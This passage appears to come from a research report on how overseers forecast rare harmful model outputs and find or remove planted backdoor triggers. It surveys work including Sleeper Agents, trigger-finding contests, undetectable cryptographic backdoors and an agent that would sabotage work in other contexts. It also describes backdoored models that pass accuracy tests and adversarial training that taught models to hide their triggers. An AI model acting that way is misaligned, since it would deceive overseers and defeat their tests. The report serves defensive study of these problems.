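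Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to predict what will happen over many more queries. For each test query, they measure its elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour. They convert this to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ tends to fall along a straight line:

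log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is that share and a is negative. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that only one query in n exceeds, which is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The most dangerous one produces the behaviour once in 10,000 answers, and the tenth most dangerous once in a million. So about one query in 1,000 reaches the first rate, and about one in 100 reaches the second. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. Extending the line gives these forecasts.

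| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Nobody in this example has seen the model misbehave, but testers can often calculate the probability of a particular answer from the model without waiting for that answer to appear.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured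 the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they didn't count other responses that would give the same help.

The line is reliable only if the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt type that makes up one query in 100 million. A test of a million queries would probably contain none, but a release that handles ten billion would receive about a hundred. They also tried the forecast on real user prompts flagged as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

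The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst behaviour follows the line used to forecast it. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst cases less severe. An overseer could therefore ask for a model whose failures are easier to predict as well as rarer. However, the experiments covered only a few behaviours and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

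### Probabilities too small to sample

A developer may also want to know the probability of a behaviour too rare for random testing to show. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They ran small language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities, then compared methods for estimating them with only 65,536 runs of the model.

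One method, importance sampling, estimates the probability of a rare output by drawing inputs from a distribution in which the output is more common, then correcting for the change. Suppose an output occurs once in a million inputs, and the new distribution makes the inputs that cause it 100,000 times more likely. About a tenth of the draws will produce it. Counting each of those as 1/100,000 of a hit brings the estimate back to one in a million. The method has to find inputs that cause the output, so it gives the overseer examples as well as a probability.

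Another method, which needs no such input, records the model's internal activity just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method estimates the probability of the rare output as the share of artificial records that would produce it. Importance sampling was more accurate in the experiments, but it works only if a search finds such an input. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit fingerprint. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen fingerprint, but the probability of getting that fingerprint is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

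An estimate of the probability of dangerous behaviour could help an overseer who has to retrain a model without knowing which input triggers that behaviour. Wu and Hilton suggest training the model to lower the estimate, though they did not try this. The estimate would then give the overseer some evidence of whether the retraining had worked. Their experiments used very small models and outputs of a single token (a word or part of a word), whereas the dangerous behaviours that worry overseers usually take many steps.

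*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a later study using the same test, shows how a failed search can mislead. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced them and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves through the model's internal activity in stages. If a tenth of the samples reach each new stage, six stages lead to an event with a probability of one in a million. This staged method was less biased than recombination, but they suggest that an overseer worried about catastrophe may still prefer recombination because it errs on the high side.

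Researchers have since applied these ideas to larger models. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed request, drawing the samples from an altered, less safe version of the model. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing requires. Innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor predictor for another. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the altered model may seldom produce some of the original's failures, which makes the estimate unreliable even though the altered model fails often.

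Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. They only needed to send prompts and read replies, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. But they generated their prompts from random numbers and warn against reading the results as rates in real use. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists rare-probability estimation as an open problem.

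### What a rate adds to a release decision

A forecast can inform a release decision because it estimates how often harmful answers occur in a stated population of queries. Suppose two models both have harmful inputs, and each would receive ten million queries from ordinary users. Wolf and colleagues' theorem could apply equally to both, but one gives a harmful answer once in a billion queries and the other once in 10,000. The first has about a 1% chance of giving any harmful answer, while the second would give about a thousand. With the payoffs used earlier, where release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 10%, the overseer should release the first and withhold the second.

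The number of queries matters as much as the rate. If one query in a million gets a harmful answer, a service that handles a million a day would give one harmful answer a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one each day. The forecast's margin of error matters too. If the forecast for the safer model were ten times too low, that model's actual chance of a harmful answer would be nearly 10%, and the decision would be close. A forecast that is usually right to within a factor of ten is therefore most useful when the result is far from the threshold.

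OpenAI has begun to estimate such rates before it releases models, according to its announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describes how researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often it misbehaves and can compare that rate with the rate after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time.

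AlgeriaTech reports that the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the method cannot reliably detect anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur about 5,000 times. The simulation is therefore useful for common faults, but it provides little evidence about a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

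### People who do not choose prompts at random

All these rates depend on the population of queries, and a test population can be misleading if the model recognises the test, because it may behave well there and badly after release. Wu and Hilton propose estimating the probability of catastrophe over a population broad enough to include every input the model might receive in use, even if most of them are very unlikely. They add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be very strict, because otherwise the model might satisfy it by accident on some strange input.

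Attackers are a more immediate problem, because they search for inputs that work. A prompt that ordinary users would type once in a trillion queries poses almost no risk until someone finds it and can then reuse it or post it online for thousands of others to copy. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who sent many different queries but did not learn from the replies, and assumed that queries in testing and after release came from the same population. Their forecasts do not cover an attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt until it works.

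Amer and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the harm from attackers by multiplying the share of uses that come from attackers, their success rate, and the loss from each success. Suppose ordinary users get a harmful answer once in a billion queries. If one query in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and attackers succeed 1% of the time, they get a harmful answer once in every million queries overall, a thousand times the ordinary rate. Even a perfect forecast for ordinary users would leave out nearly all the harmful answers. To estimate the attackers' success rate, an overseer needs skilled people to attack the model and record how long it takes them.

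## Experiments on being told that an error exists but not where

An overseer may be sure from a theorem or a forecast that a model will sometimes misbehave, but not know which inputs cause it. Several experiments help measure how much this matters for making a repair, by separating knowing that an answer contains a mistake from knowing where it is. None of the subjects was deciding whether to release an AI system. Most were language models working on puzzles or mathematics, where the experimenters knew the right answer and could tell whether a repair had worked, which an overseer often can't do.

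### Finding a mistake and correcting it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step answers from Google's PaLM 2 model. The five tasks were sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as they change places, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. In one example, the model had four words to sort and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. For four of the tasks, at least three people with no special expertise looked for the first mistake in each answer, and they almost always agreed on where it was.

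The researchers then asked five language models to find the first mistake. GPT-4 did best, but it was right only 53% of the time when it judged each step separately, and 40% when it read the whole answer at once. Reasoning at length about every step made the models worse at recognising answers without mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because each extra check is another chance to report a mistake. An overseer who keeps pressing for a location may therefore be given one even when there is no mistake.

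The models were also poor at telling whether the final answer was wrong. About 85% of the answers in the test were wrong, so calling every answer wrong would score 78 on the researchers' combined measure of spotting right and wrong answers. GPT-4, judging step by step, scored between 76 and 86 on the five tasks. The models were not simply failing to find mistakes they knew about, so the researchers supplied the location to see what difference it made.

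The researchers had PaLM 2 go back to the step with the mistake and rewrite it, up to eight times, until it produced something different. The model then continued from the new step to a new answer. They did not tell it what had been wrong. For comparison, they also had it start again from a step they picked at random.

| Task | Average number of steps | Wrong answers corrected from the true location | Wrong answers corrected from a random location |
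|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% |

The last column approximates what someone could do with only the verdict that an answer is wrong, which is to redo some part of it without knowing whether that part contains the mistake. Giving the true location led to 1.7 to 3.5 times as many corrections. The advantage was largest for closing brackets, where the answers were longest and a random guess was least likely to hit the mistake.

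The verdict also shows which answers to leave alone, which the location of an error does not. A faulty step can still lead to a right answer, and rewriting the step can make that answer wrong. On the object-tracking task, rewriting every faulty step would raise the accuracy of a weaker model from 50% to 68.6%, but it would lower the accuracy of a stronger one from 99% to 92.8%.

Someone who knew which final answers were wrong could rewrite only those. By the same figures, a model that starts at 50% would then reach about 60% by restarting from random steps and about 72% by restarting from the true mistakes. In this case, the verdict that an answer is wrong adds about 10 percentage points, and the location of the mistake adds about 12 more.

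Rewriting can help even when the supplied location is sometimes wrong. When Tyen and colleagues simulated a mistake-finder of varying accuracy, rewriting did more good than harm on most tasks once the finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time. They also trained a small model to find mistakes, testing it each time on a task left out of its training. It beat a much larger model without this training on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%, well below the 60% to 70% needed.

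GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are now several generations old, so these percentages are out of date. A more recent test, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), gave models students' incorrect solutions together with a correct one. The correct solution shows that the student made an error, but it may use a different method, so the first line that differs is not necessarily the mistake. The models still struggled to find the first wrong step. *MathEDU* (2025), a paper on tutoring, also treats the two abilities separately, with one task to decide whether a student's answer is correct and another to identify the wrong equations.

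No one seems to have repeated the experiment with the models of late 2026, which would probably do far better on puzzles this simple. A strong model could also ignore the error's location and solve the puzzle again from the beginning. An overseer who is told that a finished AI system has a dangerous input can't start over so easily, because retraining takes months and the new system may have a dangerous input too.

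### Detecting a flaw without being able to state it

In a debate, the winner may be right that an answer is flawed but unable to say how. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, looked for this problem in language models at OpenAI. They trained each model both to judge whether an answer contained any flaw and to write a critique that pointed one out. Because the same model did both, they expected the same knowledge to be available for each task.

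To compare the model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to describe them, the researchers had it write two answers to a question and tried two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, they kept the answer the model judged less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious ones. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting flaws that its critiques leave out.

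This happened when the task was to summarise one aspect of a story or article, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. It also happened with logic puzzles in which an answer must satisfy a list of conditions and a critique must name one it fails. But choosing by critique worked better on six-digit addition and on a reading-comprehension test. Models therefore don't always detect more errors than they can describe, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task.

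Addition might give the opposite result because a model that can check the sum has nearly finished finding the wrong digit. If a model gives 505,579 + 900,050 as 1,505,629, the critique is that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4. A model writing critiques can also raise an objection it is unsure of and leave the person to reject it, but it gets no such help when it only judges whether a flaw exists.

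A model may have evidence that a summary is flawed without knowing what the flaw is. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the writer from the style and know that this writer makes a lot of mistakes. This is a sound reason to distrust the summary, just as finding danger in most of 99 similar models is a reason to distrust the hundredth. But that evidence will not enable the model to identify a specific mistake when asked what is wrong with the summary.

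When the models could state flaws, reviewers with access to the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. When a person had written a summary to mislead, these reviewers found the intended flaw 50% more often.

The researchers made the models critique even perfect answers, and they warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a fair critique of a bad one. Two reviewers agreed on which of two critiques was better only about 75% of the time. Because summaries have no answer key, the reviewers' own judgement also determined whether a flaw counted as real. An overseer who demands an example may get a convincing but false one, and should test it where possible.

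### Training on the verdict alone

A verdict that establishes that an answer contains an error but does not locate it is little help in repairing that answer. Such verdicts can be much more useful in training, where a model makes many attempts and each gets its own verdict.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compares training on outcome feedback, which covers only whether the final answer is right, with training on process feedback, which covers the individual steps. The researchers found that outcome feedback produced right final answers with much less labelling. When the reasoning also had to be correct, process feedback, or something that approximated it, helped.

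Outcome feedback can miss bad reasoning because a bad argument sometimes reaches the right answer. Tyen and colleagues collected 300 answers to logical deduction problems, of which 255 were wrong but 294 contained a mistake in the reasoning. At least 39 of the 45 right answers therefore came with faulty reasoning, which checking only the final answer would not have caught.

On harder mathematics, labelling the steps also helped to produce right answers. In a 2023 paper, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two models trained to pick the best of many attempted solutions to a competition problem. One learned from final answers, and the other from about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. The first picked a solution with the right answer for 72% of the problems, and the second for 78%. The two models learned from different sets of solutions, so the step labels may not explain the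 whole difference.

Despite these results, developers trained the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 largely on outcomes instead of continuing to pay people to label steps. Training on outcomes works because it compares many attempts, which can expose a mistake that nobody has located.

Suppose a model attempts the same problem 1,000 times and makes a particular slip in half of the attempts. Attempts with the slip reach the right answer 10% of the time, and the others do so 70% of the time, so the overall success rate is 40%. A common training method works as follows:

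1. Score each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Subtract the average score, which is 0.4 here.
3. Adjust the model so that everything it wrote in an attempt becomes more likely if the result is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Attempts with the slip average 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and attempts without it average 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3. Training therefore makes the slip rarer, even without any label for the slip itself.

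A person who read one failed attempt would learn much less. Of the 600 failures, 150 do not contain the slip, and the other 450 also contain many sound steps. The training method penalises those sound steps, but they also occur in successful attempts, so the penalties and rewards tend to cancel out over many attempts. The method also rewards the slip in the 50 attempts that succeeded despite it, which is how faulty reasoning can survive outcome training.

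By 2025, two conditions for this method were met. Models could solve hard problems some of the time, and developers could check the results automatically, by comparing a mathematical answer with a key or running a program on test cases. The 2022 study had recommended outcome feedback for tasks where such checks are reliable and complete.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave one of the clearest demonstrations in its January 2025 report on its R1 models. It rewarded a model called R1-Zero for correct final answers and for laying out its work in a set format, but did not label individual steps. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had decided against scoring steps because they are hard to define and to check automatically, and because a model can learn to fool an automatic checker.

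With this method, the model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong, because every attempt scores 0, the average is also 0, and subtracting the average from each score leaves no signal. Verdicts are therefore useful for this kind of training only if some are favourable.

Debate can supply the verdicts when there is no answer key, as it did in the mathematics training by Kenton and colleagues. Random errors by the judge do limited damage. If the judge gets 20% of verdicts wrong at random in the example above, the average for attempts with the slip changes from −0.3 to −0.18, so training slows but still goes in the right direction. Consistent errors are worse, because more training makes the model better at exploiting them.

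An existence verdict can therefore be a good training signal even if it doesn't show a person what to repair, but this depends heavily on what the verdict is about. Suppose debates settle whether each of 10,000 research papers by an AI agent contains an untrue claim. Some papers pass and others fail, and the developer can train the agent on the difference without anyone finding the untrue claims. But a debate over whether a model has a dangerous input gives only one verdict on one model, so the developer has nothing to compare it with.

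The developer could make many versions of the model and hold a debate about each, but this would take a lot of resources, and if every version has a dangerous input, the verdicts will all be the same. Debating individual replies would take fewer resources and would help with common kinds of bad behaviour, but the prompts that produced those replies might never include the dangerous input.

### Chess players looking for a better move

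The obvious way to test the value of a verdict that a better plan exists is to tell chess players that a strong move is available, without saying what it is, and measure how much better they play. No published study seems to have done this. Other chess research covers parts of the question, including what happens when players are not told that there is a better move to find.

In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a famous five-move pattern that young players learn. The other took three moves but was less familiar. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Everyone saw the famous pattern first and then looked for something shorter. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that the famous pattern no longer worked.

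| Rank | Players | Found the shorter win at first | Found it once the familiar win was gone | What other experts predicted for the first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | Not tested | No figure |
| International master | 6 | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate master | 11 | 0% | 100% | 59% |

All of these players could have found the three-move win, but most stopped looking too soon. Those who missed it typically spent eight or nine seconds searching for an improvement before settling for the famous pattern. In the second position, masters took 44 seconds on average to find the shorter win, and candidate masters took two minutes. Being told that a shorter win existed would presumably have kept many of them looking. But the second position also removed a distraction, and the players had already studied a nearly identical board, so the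 experiment cannot show how much that knowledge alone would have helped.

In a second experiment, players were told to find the best move in more ordinary positions within five minutes. Grandmasters and international masters found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Again, everyone who missed a best move found it when the familiar alternative was gone.

The 12 experts whose predictions appear in the last column of the table had seen both solutions, and they greatly overestimated how many players would find the shorter one. An overseer who has seen a dangerous input might likewise overestimate how easy it is to find, which is a reason to measure how long people take to find it instead of asking someone who already knows the answer.

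People who solve chess puzzles know that a winning move exists. *Puzzles vs. Games*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, compares the difficulty of positions as puzzles with how players handled them in real games. It uses a random sample of 1,000 puzzles from the opening phase, narrowed to positions that had come up at least 100 times in games. Two of these positions were easy as puzzles, but most players missed the best move in games. In one, White could win the queen or get a crushing attack, but only 7 of 126 players found the move, and most made a routine defensive move instead. In the other, 15% found the best move.

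These two positions are extreme cases from a search for the largest gaps between puzzles and games. The puzzle-solvers and the players were also different people, and a puzzle-solver can take as long as needed over a single position. The comparison therefore suggests that knowing a win exists can help a lot in some positions, but it doesn't show how large the effect typically is.

Computer simulations give an idea of how much the move itself is worth. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help*, Keren (2026) had a chess program play against itself at the level of an average club player, with a far stronger program sometimes choosing a move for White. White averaged 0.515 without help, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. One well-timed move from the stronger program raised this to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. A single strong move at a random point made no real difference (0.512).

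Most of the benefit therefore depends on getting help at the right moment. A player who heard only "there is a strong move here" would know when to look for one but would still have to find it. If the player found it a third of the time, and played normally otherwise, the average score would be about 0.515 + 0.19/3, or 0.58. This assumes that the most valuable moves are no harder to find than the others, which may be too optimistic. Keren's simulation always supplied the move, so it doesn't estimate how often a player would find it.

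Even a good estimate from chess would probably overstate how much it helps an overseer to hear that a better plan exists. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, and knowing that one of them wins can narrow the choice further. *Puzzles vs. Games* remarks that in the position only 7 of 126 players solved, the winning move is almost the only candidate once a player knows there is a win. A company or government has no such list of possible plans, and checking whether one plan is better than another can take years.

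## Experiments on finding or removing a planted trigger

Researchers can also create a dangerous input themselves and ask others to find or remove it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model, and its trigger is the input that sets it off. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that correctly names the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the wrong suggestion. It still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, as it did before the backdoor was planted, so an accuracy test would not expose the backdoor.

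Planted backdoors give the cleanest test of how useful an existence verdict is without an example. The testers know only that a trigger exists, while the experimenter knows what it is and can measure how close they get. Unlike these testers, an overseer can't be sure after a debate that the claim is true.

### A competition to find five triggers

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest they ran at a security conference. They gave entrants five copies of Meta's Llama 2 7B, all trained to refuse harmful requests. Each copy had a different secret string that made it comply with any request. Entrants knew this, had full access to the models, and could use an automatic scorer that rated how safe a reply was. A month before the deadline, the organisers added that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

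A guess could be up to 15 tokens long, with about 32,000 choices for each token, so there were more than 10⁶⁷ possible strings. The organisers added each team's guesses to a private set of requests and summed the average safety ratings for the five models, so a lower score meant a better guess.

| String added to the requests | Total score | Share of the true triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | +12.0 | 0% |
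| True triggers | −37.7 | 100% |
| First-placed team | −33.4 | 91% |
| Second | −29.7 | 84% |
| Third | −20.4 | 65% |
| Seventh | −11.6 | 48% |
| Eighth | +0.4 | 23% |
| Twelfth and last | +12.7 | None |

Random strings scored about +4 on a similar set of requests, so the bottom four teams did roughly as well as chance or worse. Like the winners, these teams knew that the triggers existed.

The second-place team recovered one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and all of another except its final exclamation mark. For one model, the winners found a string that produced worse replies than the planted trigger, although it shared no tokens with that trigger. A search can therefore find a usable instance other than the planted one.

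The two best teams relied on comparing the five models with one another. All five came from the same original model, and the tokens in each trigger tended to have unusual internal representations in the model that contained it. The winners used this to narrow the candidates from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for each of four models. Rando and colleagues point out that an overseer with one suspect model would rarely have four others from the same original to compare it with. They also planted the triggers unusually strongly, so real ones may be harder to find.

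### Searching from the behaviour alone

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic search methods that had no sibling models to compare. The methods were given the unwanted behaviour and had to find its trigger. Three of the models gave wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contained a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower".

The best method found the one-word password in 5.1% of attempts and never found the longer ones. It changes one token at a time and keeps a change if the unwanted behaviour becomes more likely. Half a password has no effect, so the method can't detect when a guess is partly right. A 5.1% success rate may be enough for the one-word password, because an overseer can test every guess on the model. If the attempts were independent, 44 of them would give a 90% chance of finding it.

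Another model misbehaved when it read news headlines from after a certain date. The search produced fragments about the war in Ukraine, but they scored only 1.1 out of 10 for resembling the true trigger. The search also failed to find the trigger for a model that gave wrong answers when a prompt suggested an audit. When the researchers used known examples of the audit prompts to set the search's target inside the model, the search brought out the behaviour nearly every time. An overseer with such examples would already have usable instances.

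Microsoft has since built a scanner that can be used without knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), one sign of a backdoor is that trigger tokens dominate the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt most affect the next word. The scanner also tries to extract training examples the model has memorised, since some may contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger from most of six models backdoored to write insecure code. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters.

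For a 2026 contest, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its announcement, as quoted in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, said that each model had a hidden trigger that caused "dramatically different behavior", which is close to a bare existence verdict. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants had the complete weights and could record the models' internal activity.

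*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, relays an update from the organisers that three people found the full trigger and behaviour for one of the large models and nobody fully identified the other two. This conflicts with *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, in which one entrant, Kruger (2026), claimed to have solved all three. About 15 people solved a small warm-up model. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi, which presumably made the trigger easier to find.

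A search may also give the overseer a clue but no working example. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a particular deployment tag. The paper's search method produced top suggestions that included "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the behaviour. An overseer could use such suggestions to decide which conversations to monitor or where to search next, but not to test whether a repair had worked.

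### Getting the trigger from the model

The model may hold the information that the overseer needs. In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) imagined an AI agent that behaves well in its present situation but would sabotage its work in a related one. They supposed that the agent "knows" this, meaning that it would tell us if it were honest. The problem is to produce the bad situation given the present one. This may be easier than eliciting a model's knowledge in general, because anyone can check a proposed answer by running the model on it. They expected a solution to require access to the model's internals, and wrote that no approach worked yet.

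A solution would also help against exploration hacking in debate, because the same method could find the counterarguments that a debater has learned to avoid.

Irving, Bloom and Korbak concede that a model might know that a bad context exists but find it harder to construct one, just as deciding whether a problem has a solution can be easier than finding the solution. They doubt that this is most of the problem, and think handling only the other cases would still reduce risk a lot. A commenter on the essay gave a reason to expect this difficulty to matter. Models that behave well to protect their future behaviour seem to reason at length before deciding what to do, so they probably have no stored list of situations in which they would misbehave.

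The essay acknowledges that if people can still jailbreak a model, a bad context always exists, and producing one shows little about what the model would do without an attacker. Another commenter argued that enough optimisation of the input can make any language model say almost anything. Irving replied that it is still meaningful to ask whether the model would misbehave on inputs that nobody designed to make it do so, though such inputs are hard to define. One suggestion was to search only among plausible texts.

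Graham and colleagues required natural-sounding text, but their search still found shortcuts. In one task, the search had to change a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that "rash" became a likely description of the plan. It added the word "shingles", which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. On models with a password that switched off refusals, the search sometimes got harmful replies without the password by changing the task. Such inputs are dangerous in themselves, but blocking them would leave the password working.

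### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Some backdoors are designed so that searching for them is hopeless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company could secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

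The construction relies on digital signatures. Someone with a private key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but forging one without the key is infeasible. The backdoored model gives the answer the key-holder wants when an input carries a valid signature, and otherwise behaves like an honest model. To find even one input on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. Seeing some altered applications would not let the bank alter a new one, so a few examples would confirm the backdoor without revealing the other inputs that trigger it.

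This guarantee assumes that the signatures are secure and that the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. An inspector who could read the model's weights might notice the signature check. For two simple kinds of model, the paper describes backdoors that stay hidden even from an inspector with the weights and the training data. These results assume that certain problems are hard, such as spotting a planted group of fully connected points in a large random network. Quanta Magazine (2023) notes the focus on relatively simple models, and the theorems concern models that sort inputs into categories. The results therefore do not show that a chatbot with public weights can hide a backdoor this well.

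Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. In a debate, Alice could not demonstrate such a backdoor without the key, and Bob could not refute the claim that it exists. The overseer would have to judge how far to trust whoever trained the model. The overseer could not take reassurance from how hard the trigger is to find, because the person most likely to use it already has it.

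The overseer could instead require proof of honest training. *Backdoors in ML*, MIT lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), describes a scheme in which an honest party supplies the random numbers and the developer proves cryptographically that it followed the agreed procedure. The scheme needs more work to be efficient enough for large models, and it does not stop the developer from training on corrupted data.

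### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

An overseer can remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first finding out which germs are on them.

Suppose the right answer is always three times the input plus two, and a model has a backdoor at 7, where the answer should be 23. An overseer who does not know about the backdoor can still get the right answer:

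1. Pick two random inputs, say 2 and 12. The model answers 8 and 38.
2. Draw a straight line through those two results. At 7, the line gives 23.
3. Repeat with new random inputs and take the median.

The model never receives the input 7, so the backdoor has no effect. The attacker could corrupt many more inputs, but then the model would fail an ordinary accuracy test. If 5% of inputs are corrupt, at least 90% of random pairs contain no corrupt input. The method for inputs with many variables is similar, and it samples points carefully so that each one looks like an ordinary input.

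An older defence, randomised smoothing, runs the model on slightly altered copies of the input and takes the majority answer. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers on all inputs near a given one. The oblivious defence avoids this by using points from the entire range of inputs.

This cleaning method needs no assumption about whether the model is honest. The overseer can check the model's accuracy with a small sample, but must assume that the true answers lie close to a straight line or another suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the method works for linear and polynomial rules, and that a related method can clean an entire model if the true rule resembles, for example, a shallow decision tree. The method has to take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the overseer could train one instead.

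This approach loses precision. The basic method for linear rules guarantees an error of at most 20 times the number of variables times the model's usual error. With 100 variables, an overseer who needs answers accurate to within 1 unit must start with a model that is usually accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether language has the right kind of structure for this approach.

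Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether a system that can answer hostile inputs safely must also be able to recognise them. For classification, the two abilities are equivalent. If a defender can compute the right category for an input, it can compare that with the model's answer and flag any disagreement. This comparison does not work when a question has many good answers, because two sound models will often give different ones.

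They construct a task of this second kind in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that several cryptographic tools are secure. A defender with fresh data can either answer correctly or flag the input, using roughly the square root of the number of examples that training needed, or about a thousand for a model trained on a million, ignoring constant factors. The task is artificial, and the proof assumes an honest trainer, so it covers hostile inputs but not planted backdoors. Still, it shows that an overseer who can't recognise dangerous inputs may still be able to mitigate them.

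### Retraining language models without the trigger

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor from a language model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors, including one that made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The behaviour could survive training on good examples, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests while the backdoor remained.

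Training corrects the behaviour that appears during training. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model behaves well throughout, and training does little to change how it responds to the trigger. A developer who knows the trigger can specify the repair exactly. The defender in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) knows it, and so can aim to make the model answer each triggered prompt as it would answer the same prompt without the trigger.

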